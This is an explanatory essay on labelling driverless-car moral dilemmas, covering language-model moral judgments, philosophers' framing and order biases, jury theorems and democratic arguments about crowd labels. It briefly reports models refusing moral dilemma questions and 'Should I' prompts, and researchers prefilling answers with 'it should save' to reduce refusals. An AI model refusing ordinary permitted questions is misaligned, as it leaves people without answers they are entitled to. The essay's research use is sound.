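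Their score is a distance calculated from six percentages, such as how often a model spares the young. Only Llama 3.1 70B and two versions of Llama 3 scored below 0.6. A coin toss would do well here too, scoring about 0.5 against the worldwide percentages. Jin and colleagues found that the worst-scoring models tended to have extreme preferences.

Scores were no worse in languages with fewer speakers. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The model's preferences varied by language, but the variation didn't clearly follow culture. Georgian, Filipino and Maltese fell into one group, in which the model valued animals more than in other languages. Translation errors or uneven training data could explain this just as well as cultural differences.

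Many models also refused to answer. Jin and colleagues reduced refusals by starting the model's answer for it, up to the words "it should save". Models still answered more readily about species and numbers than about sensitive attributes such as gender. A refusal works like a labelling function that abstains, and the missing labels are concentrated in dilemmas about sensitive attributes.

Researchers can also get a particular group's labels by telling the model whom to imitate. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, put instructions such as "You are a progressive person" before 10,000 dilemmas. They tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and two models from 2023. GPT-4o's preferences changed most with politics. It favoured people of high social status when told it was conservative and people of low status when told it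 was progressive. Real conservatives and progressives gave similar answers on the Moral Machine, so the model exaggerated their differences.

### Wording

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) shows that a prompt's wording can make a model appear to hold a moral view it doesn't have. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to divert a trolley to save five people, but the study found that it was refusing to answer "Should I...?" because the question asks for advice. When the prompt asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models mostly answered that it was. Counting the refusals as votes against diverting the trolley would have produced the wrong label.

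A model's verdict can also depend on who narrates the dilemma. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used everyday conflicts instead of crashes. It found that 37.9% of dilemmas kept the same verdict when superficial details changed but got a different one when the point of view changed. Jin and colleagues reworded their dilemmas five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases.

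*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that the order and wording of questions also shift human judgements, and Kallioinen and colleagues found that viewpoint affected judgements in virtual reality. But people in a crowd react to a question differently, so some of their errors cancel out. If one model labels every dilemma with one prompt, any bias in that prompt can affect the whole set. Presenting both orders and several wordings reduces the problem.

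### Published results in the training data

The Moral Machine's findings have been public since 2018, so a model's training data may include the finding that people prefer to save the young. The model's agreement with the crowd would then come partly from published research, and might not extend to questions that nobody has surveyed.

Takemoto notes that most companies don't disclose their training data, so it is impossible to check whether the models learned from the published findings. He considers memorisation an unlikely explanation, because his software generates new combinations of characters that no model is likely to have seen word for word. But a model that has learned the nine published preferences can apply them to any new combination. However, a model that simply copied the findings should match the direction of each preference, and several models didn't. GPT-4o, for example,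 slightly favoured sparing large people over fit ones, the opposite of the crowd's preference.

Evidence from other moral questions suggests that language models match human judgments better on familiar scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 30 scenarios from an earlier study and found that they closely matched human ratings. They no longer did so after small changes in wording that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) approved of diverting the trolley in the classic dilemma, but this is weak evidence of how models judge unfamiliar cases, since few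 moral problems appear in print more often.

In a better test, researchers would survey people on new dilemmas with unfamiliar attributes and record the models' answers before publishing the human ones.

### Training a model towards a stated preference

The models discussed so far had whatever preferences their training produced. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) chose the preferences and trained an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to follow them. They trained two versions, each on 400 worked examples of a game in which two players decide in turn whether to cooperate. The self-interested version learned to maximise its own payoff. The moral version gave equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, based on Kant's principle that people should act on rules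 they could want everyone to follow.

None of the training examples mentioned cars. Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on two of the American surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, with 200 runs per survey. Every response from both versions, and from the original GPT-4o, was that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, an answer that about three-quarters of people gave. The models' responses differed on how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a companion to save 20 pedestrians.

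| Likelihood of buying the car (0–100) | With a family member | With a coworker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human respondents | 27 | 36.5 |
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Self-interested version | 20 | 87.5 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 |

The self-interested version's answers seem inconsistent with its training, although Lu and colleagues see them as consistent. The buyer dies in both scenarios, so a purely self-interested buyer should reject the car whoever else is inside, and should want one that always protects its passengers. Yet this version's rated likelihood of buying the protective car was 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. The moral version's answers were steadier, but they were also close to the original model's. Training on the game clearly changed the answers, but the intended preference did not reliably transfer to the driving scenarios.

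The runs that averaged 20 had a standard deviation of 40, the largest possible for that average. This means the model answered 100 in about a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest, so a researcher who asked only once would have recorded either 0 or 100.

Training models on moral theories has had mixed results elsewhere. In *MoralReason* (2025), training shifted models towards utilitarian and deontological answers but failed for virtue ethics. Training on people's decisions is a more straightforward way to predict those decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 3,960 human choices between patients and substantially improved their predictions of the same population's decisions. The models extended a set of crowd labels, but researchers still had to collect those labels from people first.

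### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas instead of labeling the right action in each. They wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point.

The dilemmas come from areas such as healthcare, education and business, but the method would work for driving. Suppose an expert wrote three criteria for a brake-failure case:

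- The answer considers how certain the car can be about who will die (+3).
- It considers whether the passengers accepted a risk that the pedestrians did not (+2).
- It ranks the victims by social status (−3).

An answer that discusses uncertainty but not risk, and doesn't rank anyone, meets the first and third criteria. It scores 6 of 8 points (75%) whether it recommends staying on course or swerving.

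To check that the criteria don't favour one conclusion, the team had experts write strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. Scoring answers against criteria suits cases in which experts disagree about the verdict but can agree on what a good answer must address, such as those that divided the German commission. The criteria don't specify what a car should do, so a company could use them to review the reasons for a policy it writes in advance, but it would still have to choose the policy.

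Another language model grades the answers, because checking thousands of criteria by hand is slow. The written reasoning of 14 models from 2025 met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the criteria were partly to blame. By their count, 44% of the criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard, for example because they required one particular line of argument. Rewriting these raised the average score of 13 mostly newer models from 70.9 to 89.3. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own criteria, they covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had listed.

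That is good evidence that models can identify the considerations experts care about. The higher scores are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.4 classified some expert criteria as too specific and proposed the new wording. The rewritten test also barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

Other researchers have asked people to rate models' moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Opinions about AI could influence such ratings, so Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, hid the source when 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4. Even blind ratings measure how good an explanation seems to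 readers. Readers could give high marks to fluent arguments both for swerving and for staying on course, which would leave the dilemma without a label.

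## Whether trained philosophers judge more reliably than lay people

A researcher who wants better labels than a crowd can give might turn to moral philosophers, who have spent years thinking about cases like the trolley problem. Experiments on philosophers' verdicts have so far given little support to the idea that philosophical training gives people moral expertise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority nonetheless believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of.

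### The expertise defence

Since the early 2000s, experimenters have found that lay people's verdicts on moral cases shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read the cases. This threatens the common philosophical practice of using verdicts on cases as evidence for or against moral theories. The usual reply, known as the expertise defence, is that trained philosophers should be less easily swayed by such details, so findings about lay people don't discredit philosophers' verdicts. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* repeats a comparison from this debate, that nobody distrusts mathematicians because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series.

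Researchers can't test whether philosophers' moral judgements are more reliable than lay people's by marking the philosophers' answers right or wrong. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that there is no generally accepted way to check whether a moral claim is true, and that most of the methods philosophers like themselves rely on moral intuitions.

Consistency is easier to test than accuracy. Suppose researchers split a group at random and give both halves the same crash dilemma, but ask one half whom the car should save and the other half whom it should kill. If 70% of the first half and 50% of the second choose to swerve, at least 20% of the whole group would have answered differently with the other wording. Each of those people would be wrong under one of the two wordings, whatever the right answer is.

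A judge can pass such a test and still be wrong. For example, someone who always protects the people on the left would pass easily. The test also assumes that the changed detail is morally irrelevant, which people sometimes dispute.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases to philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. One pair used the two main trolley cases: diverting a runaway vehicle towards one person to save five (Switch), and pushing someone into its path instead (Push). Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both actions the same rating.

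| Group | Switch first | Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who start with Push usually condemn it, and then rate Switch about as harshly. Those who start with Switch tend to accept it but still condemn Push. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as anyone else's, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

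Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would weaken the order effect. They compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants saw a variant of Push in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Across the whole sample, the average badness rating for Switch was 3.2 out of 7 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of Push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

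The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments against their first reaction and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case) and were less likely to rate the two cases the same. But reflection did not detectably reduce the effect of order.

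Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the relevant cases and principle (77%), said they had held a stable opinion before the study (40%), or considered themselves experts on the issue (20%) than among the other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, a shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 10 points for the remaining philosophers. This comparison included only 99 professors and the difference was not significant (p = 0.06), so it does not show that ethicists judge less reliably.

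Order may also influence which principles philosophers accept. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers in the first study endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. When a second pair of cases influenced them in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suspects that some philosophers chose a principle to justify verdicts that the order had already influenced.

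The larger study did not reproduce this result, with 59% endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. It is therefore uncertain whether order affects endorsement of principles, which makes it harder to decide whether to ask ethicists for labelling functions instead of verdicts.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Participants in the 2015 study also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. A similar scenario described a nuclear accident.

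| First scenario participants read | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Other academics who chose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worded as lives saved | 32% | 43% |
| Worded as deaths | 79% | 83% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that these answers can be defended by reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. If participants had read it that way, the same wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario they read. Instead, their second answers moved towards those the opposite wording had produced. Many of the philosophers also knew this kind of experiment and presumably understood that the numbers were exact.

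Taking a majority vote among philosophers would increase the effect of wording. If five of them answered independently at the rates in the table, a majority would choose the gamble 93% of the time after reading about deaths and 19% of the time after reading about lives saved. The gap between the wordings would grow from 47 points for one philosopher to 74 for the panel. Voting cancels out individual quirks but not the effect of wording, because everyone on the panel has read the same text.

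### Five biases in ethicists and lay people

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested a wider range of biases in an online experiment. They matched experts, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, with an equal number of lay people. Each participant read five moral scenarios, which were either all worded to raise agreement with a proposed action or all worded to lower it.

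In the Focus scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. In one version, the result of the noise is worded as the five being saved, and in the other as the fisherman being killed. In the table, "clear" means an effect was significant in a two-sided test, and "weak" means it was significant only in a less demanding one-sided test.

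| Scenario | What the researchers varied | Effect on ethicists | Effect on lay people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | Whether the question mentions saving or killing | None found | Clear |
| Prospect | Whether a risky choice is described by lives saved or lost | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | How people mentally group gains and losses | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the person acting is "you" or someone else | None found | None found |
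| Decoy | Whether there is an extra option that should be irrelevant | Weak | Weak |

Averaged over the five scenarios, wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among lay people, but the difference was not significant. In an earlier version of the paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) report that ethicists were less biased than lay people on the Focus and Prospect scenarios, with no significant difference on the other three.

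The evidence for those two advantages is thin. Wiegmann acknowledges that only the Prospect advantage (p = 0.006) would remain significant after a correction for testing several scenarios, though he thinks the Focus result would probably replicate. The Prospect result also seems to conflict with the 2015 study, in which philosophers were, if anything, slightly more sensitive to the wording than other academics. The different comparison groups may explain this. If ethicists' advantage over lay people comes from general education, it would disappear when they are compared with other people who have graduate degrees.

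The test of perspective revisited a result from Tobia and colleagues, who had asked 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates about a traveller who can save 19 prisoners by shooting one. Among philosophers, 36% said there was an obligation to shoot when the traveller was "you", but only 9% did when he was "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% saying so for "you" and 53% for "Jim". A trolley case given to 49 philosophers produced a similar reversal when compared with earlier results for students.

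The original experiments had only about 25 to 30 philosophers per version. Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect in either group with a high-powered test, and they mention another failed replication. The original finding was probably a fluke, so it shouldn't be used as evidence that philosophers are unreliable. It also differs from the viewpoint effects in the virtual-reality driving study, where people watched a crash from a spot where the car might hit them.

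### What quick verdicts may miss

Rini separates two skills that philosophers might have. Their intuitions might be less easily distorted than other people's, or equally unreliable but better used, because philosophers discard weak ones and check the rest against each other. Shifting verdicts count against only the first skill. She treats the 2012 question about the doctrine of double effect as a test of the second, but argues that neither result settles the matter. She doubts that the answers were "considered judgments", the only kind that John Rawls accepted in 1951 as evidence for moral theories. Considered judgments are confident and stable, and concern cases that are not especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life.

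Rawls's conditions for considered moral judgments would exclude verdicts on a dilemma in which a car must kill either a child or a pensioner, because such a case is difficult and extremely rare. Philosophers can leave these cases out when they build a theory, but someone labelling a dataset has to label every case, so appealing to Rawls's conditions defends philosophy better than it defends expert labels.

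Rini's main objection is that the cases were too familiar. Philosophers had seen them before and could have repeated their earlier answers, so it is odd that order affected their judgments at all. She concludes that the studies probably measured fleeting or unstable reactions that philosophers wouldn't build a theory on. The 2015 study weakens this explanation, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were just as susceptible to order effects. However, self-reports are poor evidence of stability, because few professionals like to admit that their opinions waver.

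Rini estimates that the manipulations affected more than a quarter but less than half of the philosophers. She bases this on the difference between the two groups' answers, which gives only a minimum for the share affected, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

Philosophers' skill may show more in their arguments than in their first reactions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers and other groups did. A philosopher could be no better than a lay person at judging which way a car should swerve, yet much better at spotting that a proposed rule contradicts itself. This possibility is compatible with all the experiments' findings, and it is a reason to have philosophers write criteria for good reasoning,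 as MoReBench did.

Survey conditions are also unlike philosophical work. Philosophers normally have a question in mind when they consider a case, and they have months to revise their answer after colleagues object. They rarely judge several cases in a row within a few minutes, which is almost exactly what they have to do in a labelling session.

### Asking an ethicist for labels

None of these experiments used autonomous vehicles, so they don't show how often an ethicist's label for a crash would change. Some of the effects may be smaller for crash dilemmas. Ratings of Switch, the trolley case most like a swerving car, changed the most, but that was because people had just read about a pushing case. The Moral Machine has no pushing cases, and its average effects stayed nearly constant through a session. The wording of the question is more likely to affect labels, because any crash dilemma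 can be worded as a choice of whom to save or whom to hit.

Collecting one quick verdict per dilemma from one ethicist is a poor design because it doesn't show whether the ethicist would answer differently if the dilemma were reworded. A better procedure would put each dilemma to the same ethicist twice, some weeks apart, with the wording and the order of the cases changed. If the two answers differ, the researcher could record an abstention. This would require twice as many judgments and leave some dilemmas unlabeled, but the ethicist would have given each remaining label under both wordings.

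Even a small expert advantage could be useful in a large dataset. If 10% of lay answers and 7% of ethicists' answers depended on the wording, ethicists would give 300 fewer such answers in every 10,000. But lay people are cheaper and far more numerous, and a researcher can show each wording to half of them so that the wording doesn't favour one outcome in the combined answers. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can tell by reasoning alone which biases ethicists resist, so a researcher would have to measure their advantage on driving dilemmas before paying for it.

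The experiments did not test whether philosophers reach better rules through discussion. Participants answered alone, and even those told to reflect spent only a minute or two on a case. Members of the German ethics commission had months to hear objections and revise their wording. Discussion could expose a framing effect if one member describes a choice by the lives it saves and another by the deaths it causes. It could also reinforce the effect if all members work from the same briefing paper. Researchers could test this by giving two panels the same dilemmas in different words and comparing the rules they write.

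## Whether crowd answers should count as expert moral opinion

Weak supervision can take its rules from experts, such as philosophers, or from ordinary people, such as pedestrians, and Steed and Williams have argued for both. In the first version of their paper, posted on 5 May 2020, they favoured a small group of domain experts because ordinary users may be unable to judge. At a workshop that July, they presented the method as a way to make "collective participation" in algorithmic policy easier. In the final version, from December, they proposed collecting rules from "a focused sample of affected users". The wording of that version is still mixed, because the first step of the procedure involves participants, while the second checks that each function expresses "the expert's decision logic".

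One proposal would have experts write the rules, on the grounds that they judge better than other people, and the other would have users write them, because the system's decisions affect their lives. But both proposals measure success by how often the resulting labels agree with a crowd's choices.

Agreement with the crowd is a poor way to score expert rules. Suppose that every dilemma has a right answer, which the crowd's majority finds 70% of the time and a set of expert rules finds 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (63% of dilemmas) or both are wrong (3%), so the expert rules score 66%. Rules that copied the majority would score 100% but be right only 70% of the time. The score measures the quality of expert rules only if the crowd is already right, in which case the experts are unnecessary.

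Agreement is a more sensible target when the crowd is made up of affected users. In the kidney test, the crowd consisted of Mechanical Turk workers rather than patients or donors. Driverless cars will affect almost everyone who uses a road, so Moral Machine visitors loosely qualify as affected users. But most of them were in their twenties or thirties, and an 80-year-old on a crossing has at least as much at stake.

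### The argument from numbers

A crowd might judge as well as an expert simply because it is large. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

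If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%.

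| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

The majority vote of roughly 40 people who are each right 60% of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 90% of the time. If the theorem's assumptions held and Moral Machine respondents were right 60% of the time, the majority of the several hundred answers to a typical age dilemma would almost never be wrong, and there would be little reason to ask a philosopher instead. But if people are wrong slightly more often than right, as in the last column, a larger crowd makes the wrong label nearly certain.

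### Whether the assumptions hold for moral questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that one alternative is objectively correct. Error theorists and non-cognitivists deny that moral questions have objectively correct answers, so on their views the theorems don't apply to them.

The mathematics still applies without a moral truth if "correct" means the option that most of the population prefers. If 60% of the population would swerve, a random sample of 101 people will have a majority for swerving about 98% of the time. This sampling result explains why crowd labels can be good forecasts of public opinion, but it gives no reason to think that the public is right.

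Restricting answers to two options matches the Moral Machine's format, but the right answer may be neither. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat young and old equally. If they were right, even a large crowd could not give the correct answer when forced to choose between sparing the young and sparing the old.

Competence, the assumption that people are right more often than chance, is the hardest assumption to check. When respondents spare women 56% of the time, each person could be right 56% of the time, if sparing women is the right answer, or 44% of the time, if it is the wrong one. The split fits both equally well, so researchers have to assume competence, as they do with labelling functions.

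A majority can also be unreliable even when people are competent on average. Suppose that voters are right 80% of the time in half of all dilemmas and 40% of the time in the other half, where a common prejudice misleads them. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right in the first half but right only about 2% of the time in the second, so it is right 51% of the time overall, less often than a single voter.

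Independence fails when something other than the truth influences everyone at once. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors in a courtroom and members of many expert panels rely on a shared body of evidence. If that evidence were misleading in one trial out of ten, adding jurors could not raise the majority's accuracy above about 90%, because the evidence would mislead them together. Moral Machine respondents likewise all see the same two pictures, and many share the same traffic laws and customs.

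Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in an earlier working paper with the same title, argue that competence and independence are in tension. Within a single dilemma, people's mistakes may well be independent, but we can't assume that most people get every dilemma right. It is easier to believe that people are right more often than not across many dilemmas, but their mistakes then cluster in the hard cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the idea that huge groups are infallible.

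These problems affect experts too. The 14 members of the German ethics commission heard the same outside specialists, and experiments on philosophers' biases have not shown that philosophers are right more often than other people. The theorem therefore doesn't show that either a crowd or a group of experts deserves the standing of a moral expert.

### Survey answers as a substitute for moral facts

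LaCroix's objection to presenting sociological facts as moral ones applies to benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. A program's score on Moral Machine data measures how closely it matches the average respondent, not how ethical it is.

Edmond Awad has said that the Moral Machine's original purpose was purely descriptive. LaCroix points out that three of its authors also worked on *A Voting-Based System*, which uses the same data to automate decisions. He treats this as a later move from describing preferences to prescribing behaviour. But the voting system was published in 2017, a year before the main Moral Machine results, so the plan to automate decisions was not an afterthought.

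LaCroix also worries that if researchers accept a set of trolley-style dilemmas as the standard test, a company could call its car ethical because it scores well. He accepts proxies if they represent the researchers' target and the researchers know what they are measuring, but nobody has shown that Moral Machine data represent what is right.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues more generally that purely factual premises can't establish what anyone ought to do. The fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, if respondents spared the younger group three times out of four, it doesn't follow that a car should do so. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

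The argument needs another premise, such as that machines ought to reflect people's actual preferences. Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They imagine a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less than other people, and cars that learn to do the same from its answers. The Moral Machine avoids this problem by leaving race out, but its designers made that ethical choice themselves and did not get it from respondents. Kim and colleagues argue that the result is neither good anthropology nor good ethics, because the designers removed one prejudice and left the other preferences unexamined. They do not object to using the data as a summary of what people prefer.

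Calling the crowd's preferences "utilities" doesn't make them expert moral opinion. Utilitarian philosophers use "utility" to mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The utilities in a model of Moral Machine answers measure only what respondents prefer, and people can prefer an outcome out of prejudice.

Kim and colleagues apply the same objection to GenEth, since ethicists' verdicts are also facts about what some people think. Its designers could reply that ethicists' intuitions usually match valid principles, but nobody can test that claim without already knowing the valid principles, and anyone who knew them could program them directly. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer expert labels to crowd labels. Anyone who uses either kind of label has to state and defend the moral premise that justifies treating an opinion as an instruction.

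Kim and colleagues would start with principles, such as respect for autonomy, and use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. For example, a survey could show whether passengers knowingly accept the risk that their car will swerve into a barrier, but not whether their acceptance matters morally.

### Doubts about verdicts on single cases

Some philosophers distrust verdicts on particular crashes, whether they come from crowds or experts. After half a century, philosophers still haven't agreed on a principle that both explains people's verdicts on trolley cases and seems morally important. For example, the psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people accept sacrificing one person to save others if a switch drops the victim onto the track through a trapdoor, but it is hard to see why this should be so much better than pushing the victim.

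The most likely explanation may be that people's verdicts respond to morally irrelevant details. If so, their verdicts on car crashes, which are very similar cases, also deserve little trust. People who think about crashes should then rely on more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars should not shift their risks onto pedestrians.

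If trolley cases mislead people because they are so artificial, as defenders of case verdicts can reply, then the Moral Machine's dilemmas may mislead people too, because they are also artificial. Adding realistic uncertainty would probably make these dilemmas harder to judge. Even if general judgements only summarize verdicts on cases, as defenders can also reply, they summarize verdicts on many kinds of cases, and trolleys and crashes are a small part of them.

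This argument favours heuristics over pairwise comparisons as a source of labels. "Save more lives" is a general judgement that people can examine before a car follows it, whereas a click on a picture is a judgement about one case. The advantage disappears if researchers derive the heuristics from the clicks, as Steed and Williams did in their vehicle test. The argument is also stronger against some crowd labels than others. The crowd's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones agree with widely held general judgements, but few people would defend a general rule of saving executives before homeless people.

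### Public morality and the law

The philosopher John Harris dismisses the Moral Machine as useless. He compares it to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, art and personal experience, and quick answers to something like a computer game can't reveal it.

Harris also accuses the project of ignoring the law. He cites an English case from 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges for killing and eating a cabin boy, even though they did so to save themselves and a third man.

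Paulo and colleagues defend the project against most of these objections. They argue that democracies can change their laws, and that public preferences may inform the changes as long as the new laws respect constitutional rights. They add that the sailors were in an emergency, whereas a rule for cars governs a whole class of accidents in advance. They agree that majorities can be wrong, but say that individuals, including moral philosophers, can be wrong too.

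They would not follow the majority in every case. In one of their examples, 70% of a population is elderly and votes that cars should save the elderly rather than the young. Such a vote targets an identifiable minority, so it has less claim to represent public morality.

Someone collecting labels could turn this into a filter by using the majority's answer unless it violates a constitutional right or targets a particular group. The filter would keep the preference for saving more people, at least in countries whose constitutions allow it, and probably remove the preferences about gender and social status. Age is harder to classify because most people belong to the young group and later to the old one.

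### Informing experts without replacing them

The Moral Machine's creators don't claim that their respondents are moral experts. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) want policy experts rather than referendums to settle ethical trade-offs, and they say that the responses alone are not sufficient to inform how anyone programs a car. They claim that experts make better policy if they know public opinion, whether or not they follow it.

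Public preferences can be used to break ties. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* describes the German rule that permits programming to reduce injuries but prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It suggests that policymakers could turn to citizens' preferences in cases like this, where it is hard to act on both parts of a rule. The public's view is fairly clear here, since most people choose to save more lives even when they can choose equality. The resulting label, "save the larger group", would combine expert and public judgement. But public preferences can break a tie only if the experts find both answers acceptable, and a commission member who thinks that offsetting victims violates their rights would not.

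Policymakers can also use public preferences to anticipate objections. Experts who overrule the public on age, for example, can prepare their reasons in advance. Awad and colleagues suggest that a rule favouring lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers could be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. This contrast seems too strong, because respondents in all five countries preferred to spare lawful pedestrians and differed only in how strongly.

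A survey can be used to forecast friction as long as it measures what people think, whether or not they are right. Because its sample was self-selected, the team recommends that governments survey representative samples of their citizens.

Awad and colleagues also see dilemmas as a first step towards questions about risk. They imagine that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Twenty people would die under either program, so neither a rule to minimise deaths nor engineering knowledge can settle which one to use.

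### A say for those who bear the risk

Program B would leave cyclists almost as unsafe as before. They are entitled to a say in whether a city allows it because they bear the risk and most of them will have had no part in choosing the technology. This holds whether or not they are good at ethics.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks who has the right to decide which principles an AI system follows, and on what basis. Under the jury theorem, that right would depend on reliability. Under the democratic argument, people have it even if they may be mistaken, as voters do in elections. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a similar argument about public hospitals in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They argue that the public has some right to have its values represented because it pays for the hospitals, and that patients who take part in planning can help staff notice problems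 early.

Under the democratic argument, self-interested answers are legitimate because people may vote in their own interest. In the virtual-reality experiments by Kallioinen and colleagues, participants who took a pedestrian's viewpoint preferred that the car endanger its occupants. This preference looks like a bias if it is treated as evidence about right and wrong, but it is legitimate as one group's say in how a city distributes risk.

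Whose answers count depends on whether they are used as moral opinion or as democratic input. A Brazilian's opinion on what is right may be as good as a German's, but Germans have a stronger claim to decide what happens on German streets. A worldwide average of website visitors' answers therefore gives no country a democratic mandate. A survey meant to provide one would sample the people who will share the road with the cars, including older people who rarely visit viral websites, and would need some way to represent children.

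Even a representative survey is a weak form of democracy. Respondents don't have to listen to the people who would lose by their choice, and nobody has to answer for the result, whereas members of a parliament at least have to face voters. Paulo and colleagues quote a limited complaint about the German commission from Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators. He accepts that governments may trust well-informed specialists, but finds it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to express their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

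### Collective reflective equilibrium

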